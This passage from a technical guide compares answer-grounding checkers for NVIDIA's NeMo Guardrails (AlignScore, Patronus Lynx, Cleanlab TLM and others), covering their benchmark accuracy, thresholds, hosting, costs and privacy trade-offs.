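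The full SelfCheckGPT method would require far more computation than NVIDIA's version. For a 200-token answer of eight sentences, it would generate 4,000 extra tokens and make 160 checking calls, which is hard to justify in a live conversation. A developer can reduce the computation NVIDIA's version needs by running it only on questions where an invented answer would do the most harm.

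## External checkers: AlignScore, Lynx and commercial services

Some models, especially small or cheap ones, do not follow the self-check prompt reliably and may reply with a paragraph instead of a yes or no. NVIDIA recommends that developers with such a model use AlignScore or Patronus Lynx, two models built to compare answers with documents. The toolkit also connects to commercial services that check answers on their own servers.

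Early results favoured specialised models. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached an average F1 of 78.7% at detecting answers with unsupported content, compared with 63.4% for prompted GPT-4-turbo. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are bad with the share of bad answers that the checker flags.) But the fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on other answers from the same collection, and general models have improved a great deal since.

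### How AlignScore scores an answer

AlignScore gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well a passage supports an answer. Zha and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It uses RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of language model that classifies text instead of writing it. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore's training data came from seven language tasks, including question answering, fact verification and summarization. Each example had a passage, a claim and a label for how well the two matched.

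AlignScore splits the evidence into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages those scores.

The averaging can hide an isolated error. If nine sentences of an answer score 0.95 and a tenth, which is invented, scores 0.05, the average is 0.86 and the answer passes. The method may also score a sentence too low if it combines facts from two chunks, since neither chunk supports all of it. For example, "Unemployment fell between February and March" could score badly if the two months' figures are in different chunks.

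NVIDIA ran AlignScore on the same MS MARCO answers as the self-check, counting a score of 0.7 or more as a pass. The last two columns apply the results to the earlier example of 1,000 answers.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Time per check | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore base | 81% | 88% | 23 ms | 88 of 100 | 171 of 900 |
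| AlignScore large | 87% | 90% | 46 ms | 90 of 100 | 117 of 900 |

Overall, the base model scored 84.5% and the large one 88.5%, which puts both between the OpenAI models and gemini-1.0-pro. NVIDIA reports that a threshold of 0.7 gave the best average accuracy in its testing. If it chose the threshold using these same answers, the scores are slightly inflated.

### The threshold in the toolkit is 0.5

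The AlignScore rail that developers install uses a different threshold from the test. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.factchecking.align_score.actions* describes a function that blocks an answer only if it scores below 0.5. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration* gives the rail the same flow as the self-check, which also has a cut-off of 0.5.

An answer that scores 0.6 would therefore have failed in the test, but the rail shows it to the user. The rail should block fewer grounded answers than in the table and let through more ungrounded ones, though the size of the difference can't be determined from NVIDIA's results. Changing the threshold makes a real difference here, unlike in the self-check, but a developer has to override the flow to use the tested value.

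### Running an AlignScore server

NVIDIA describes AlignScore as much faster than the self-check, citing an average of about 45 ms with the model loaded in memory. The sample configuration instead connects to AlignScore as a web service, which takes about 220 ms. That is slower than NVIDIA's fastest self-check, which uses gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but much faster than gpt-6-sol in the 2026 tests on RAGTruth.

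The developer has to host the AlignScore model. NVIDIA recommends using its Dockerfile, a recipe for building the server in an isolated container. Installing from source requires PyTorch 2.0.1, a 2023 version of the machine-learning library, and does not work on Python 3.11. The toolkit has supported Python 3.13 since version 0.14, so an up-to-date bot will probably need a separate environment for AlignScore. NVIDIA has also had to fix the Dockerfile, adding a missing language file in version 0.11 and resolving dependency conflicts in version 0.12.

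The sample configuration points to the large model, but the sample command for starting the server loads only the base model. A developer who copies both will call a model that the server has not loaded. NVIDIA's page does not cover what the rail does when the server cannot return a score, so it is worth stopping the server to check whether answers still get through.

An NVIDIA tutorial connects AlignScore to a chatbot about the company's software, but its two sample questions are a poor test of the rail because they probably don't trigger it. The tutorial's flow turns on fact-checking only when a user asks "about report", while one sample question is about how to use the software and the other is about using it to plan a theft.

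### Lynx

Lynx is a language model that Patronus AI fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3 to detect unsupported answers. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lynx receives the user's question, the document and the answer, then writes out its reasoning and ends with PASS or FAIL.

Seeing the question helps a checker judge short answers. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about an American football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the answer given, "Rams", is wrong. The self-check prompt omits the question, so the checker would have only the word "Rams" to compare with the match report.

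Like the self-check, Lynx tests whether the document supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. An answer can pass under Ravi and colleagues' definition even when the document is irrelevant to the question.

To test Lynx, Ravi and colleagues built HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 questions and answers from six sources, including medical and financial ones. The figures below are averages over all six sources.

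| Model | Accuracy on HaluBench |
|---|---|
| Lynx 70B | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% |
| Lynx 8B | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, without the extra training | 80.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, without the extra training | 70.4% |

The extra training clearly helped Lynx, especially the smaller model. Its lead over GPT-4o is less convincing. Ravi and colleagues write that the 70B model had the highest accuracy on every task, but in their results GPT-4o is about four points ahead on two of the six.

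The test also suited Lynx, whose 2,400 training examples came from four of the datasets that supplied test questions. For most of the sources, the researchers created bad answers by having GPT-4o make small changes to correct ones, and they used the same method for the training data. Lynx was therefore trained on the kind of error it was tested on. Annotators who checked 200 of the samples largely agreed with the labels, so the artificial errors are a bigger problem than wrong labels.

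*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five detection methods, not including AlignScore or Lynx, on artificial errors and on errors that models made naturally while answering from documents. On HaluEval, an artificial set that is also one of HaluBench's sources, every method had an F1 above 0.8, and a fine-tuned model reached 0.996. No method reached 0.7 on the natural errors. NVIDIA's MS MARCO test also used artificial errors, so AlignScore's results probably overstate its accuracy on a live bot.

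NVIDIA's *Patronus Lynx Integration* describes a flow that runs on every answer. It has no equivalent of `$check_facts`, so a developer who wants to skip the check for small talk has to add a condition. If Lynx returns no recognisable verdict, the rail blocks the answer and the bot replies, "I don't know the answer to that." The flow also receives Lynx's reasoning but does nothing with it by default. Logging it would help a developer work out why the rail had blocked a good answer.

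Patronus AI states in *Lynx* that it has retired both the Lynx model and the company's evaluation platform, and it now describes itself as a developer of training data and simulated environments. NVIDIA still links to copies of Lynx on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and developers who have a copy can keep running it, but improvements seem unlikely. The last major one may have been Lynx 2.0, an 8B model that Patronus AI advertised as 3.4% more accurate on HaluBench than version 1.1.

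NVIDIA's *Patronus Evaluate API Integration* still tells developers to sign up for Patronus's hosted platform, which ran Lynx alongside other checks. Patronus no longer offers that platform, so developers should not rely on this rail.

### Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model

Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) uses an existing language model to score answers from 0 to 1. The score combines the model's own assessment of the answer, the consistency of further samples, and the probabilities the model gives to its words. TLM evaluates the answer together with the prompt that produced it, including the question and any retrieved passages.

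NVIDIA's *Cleanlab Integration* explains that a low score can mean that the answer is wrong, or that the prompt is complex and the model might answer incorrectly if asked again. The rail will therefore sometimes block correct answers by design.

The Cleanlab rail withholds answers that score below a threshold, which is 0.6 by default. NVIDIA's 2025 post *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* uses 0.7 for a shop's customer-service bot. The shop's policy excludes undergarments, swimwear and earrings from free returns. When a customer asks about returning nose rings, the bot replies that jewellery, including nose rings, is not eligible. The answer scores 0.58 and the rail withholds it, which is reasonable because the policy never mentions nose rings.

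The post's other two examples are less persuasive. An answer about refunds leaves out the 30-day limit and the requirement for original packaging, yet it scores 0.92 and NVIDIA praises its "strict adherence" to the policy. In the third example, a customer asks for a phone number and the bot replies that it cannot provide one. That reply scores only 0.45, so the rail replaces a harmless refusal with another refusal. NVIDIA treats this as a success because the policy contains no contact details. It could also count as a false alarm, although it would be useful if the customer were then passed to a human agent, as the post suggests.

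These are three chosen examples and not a measurement of accuracy. NVIDIA also discloses that Cleanlab belongs to Inception, its programme for start-ups.

The future of the hosted TLM service is uncertain. Handshake, a careers network that also supplies AI training data, acquired Cleanlab in January 2026. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) writes that the team's "singular focus" will be research on data for training AI models. Northcutt promises to keep Cleanlab's data-cleaning package open source, but the letter does not mention the TLM service.

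A possible replacement is the public TLM repository that Cleanlab created in December 2025 under a permissive licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Cleanlab's *Quickstart* shows it running with the developer's own key from a model provider such as OpenAI. The NeMo rail uses a different package and a Cleanlab key, so a developer would probably have to write a custom action to switch.

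### Fiddler and the rest of the catalogue

NVIDIA's *Third-Party APIs* still lists Cleanlab, Fiddler and AutoAlign. Fiddler, which joined the toolkit in version 0.13, offers a hosted "faithfulness" check on answers as well as safety checks. It markets its guardrails as the industry's fastest, but that claim doesn't cover accuracy. AutoAlign sells a fact check as part of a wider set of guardrails.

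The catalogue also includes Guardrails AI, a separate project with a library of checks, but NVIDIA lists mostly safety and privacy uses for it. NVIDIA added Got It AI's Truthchecking service in version 0.9.1, deprecated it in version 0.11 and removed it from the third-party contents list in version 0.14.

### The comparison across six applications

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared Lynx 70B and TLM with three other checkers. One was a prompted judge, similar to NVIDIA's self-check but with the user's question in the prompt and a five-point scale. The others were HHEM, a small consistency model from Vectara, and Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade answers. TLM and the prompted judge both ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

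Each of the six datasets contained questions, retrieved passages, answers and correctness labels. Sardana measured AUROC, the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a high value does not show that a default threshold such as 0.6 is well chosen.

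| Dataset | Material | Best checkers |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Financial reports, often with calculations | TLM and the prompted judge |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions on company filings | TLM and the prompted judge |
| ELI5 | Simplified explanations | Prometheus and TLM, neither very accurate |
| PubmedQA | Medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Research articles on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus and the prompted judge |
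| DROP | Wikipedia passages that require counting or arithmetic | TLM, then the prompted judge |

TLM was first or among the leaders on all six datasets. Sardana did not test Lynx on four of them because its training data included them, and it was not among the leaders on the other two, FinQA and ELI5. Lynx may have been at a disadvantage because it gives only PASS or FAIL, which cannot rank answers as finely as graded scores.

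The study is not independent of Cleanlab. The paper lists Sardana's affiliation as San Jose State University, but its code is in Cleanlab's repository, and Sardana and Cleanlab co-founder Jonas Mueller (2025) published the same comparison on the company's blog. An account named AshishSardana also contributed the Cleanlab rail to NeMo Guardrails. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the code is public, but someone without a stake in TLM needs to confirm its first place.

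The prompted judge's results are more believable, because Cleanlab had no obvious reason to favour it. On FinQA, the judge did better than Lynx, HHEM and Prometheus, all specially trained models. Sardana suggests that these models may not have understood such complicated questions as well as gpt-4o-mini did. A developer whose bot already uses a capable model may therefore gain little accuracy by switching to a purpose-built checker, and could first try adding the question to the self-check prompt.

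Sardana also warns that custom models are trained on the errors of particular language models and may miss the different errors that later ones make. The argument favours Cleanlab's product, but the concern is reasonable for Lynx, whose training data dates from 2024. TLM and the self-check can switch to a newer model as soon as one is available.

### Hardware, fees and sending text elsewhere

AlignScore needs the least hardware of these checkers and can run on an ordinary CPU. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Lynx's 70B model need about 140 GB of memory, and those of its 8B model about 16 GB. NVIDIA also links to a compressed 8B version that runs on a personal computer. Lynx writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so it will usually be slower than AlignScore on the same hardware. NVIDIA does not state what hardware it used for its AlignScore timings.

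A self-hosted checker costs roughly the same whether it is busy or idle. At $1 an hour, a suitable server would cost about $730 a month. In the 2026 tests, gpt-6-sol cost about $4 per 1,000 checks, so the server would be cheaper only above roughly 180,000 checks a month. The break-even point would be about 24 million checks a month against Perplexity's decision model, which costs three cents per 1,000. Self-hosting will not save money for most bots, though some organisations will have other reasons to choose it.

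The main concern with the Cleanlab rail is privacy. It sends the prompt and the answer to Cleanlab, and in a bot that answers from internal documents, the prompt may contain confidential passages. AlignScore and Lynx can run entirely on the developer's own machines. The self-check also sends this text to a model provider if the model is hosted, but this is usually the provider whose model wrote the answer, so it has already seen the text. The same is true of the open-source version of Cleanlab's TLM if the developer uses the same provider.

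Hosted services add a network delay and usually a fee for each check. NVIDIA notes that a Cleanlab key is free, but this does not guarantee unlimited free use. When TLM samples further answers, it also needs more computation than a single yes-or-no call, so its running costs should be closer to those of the sampling check than the document check.
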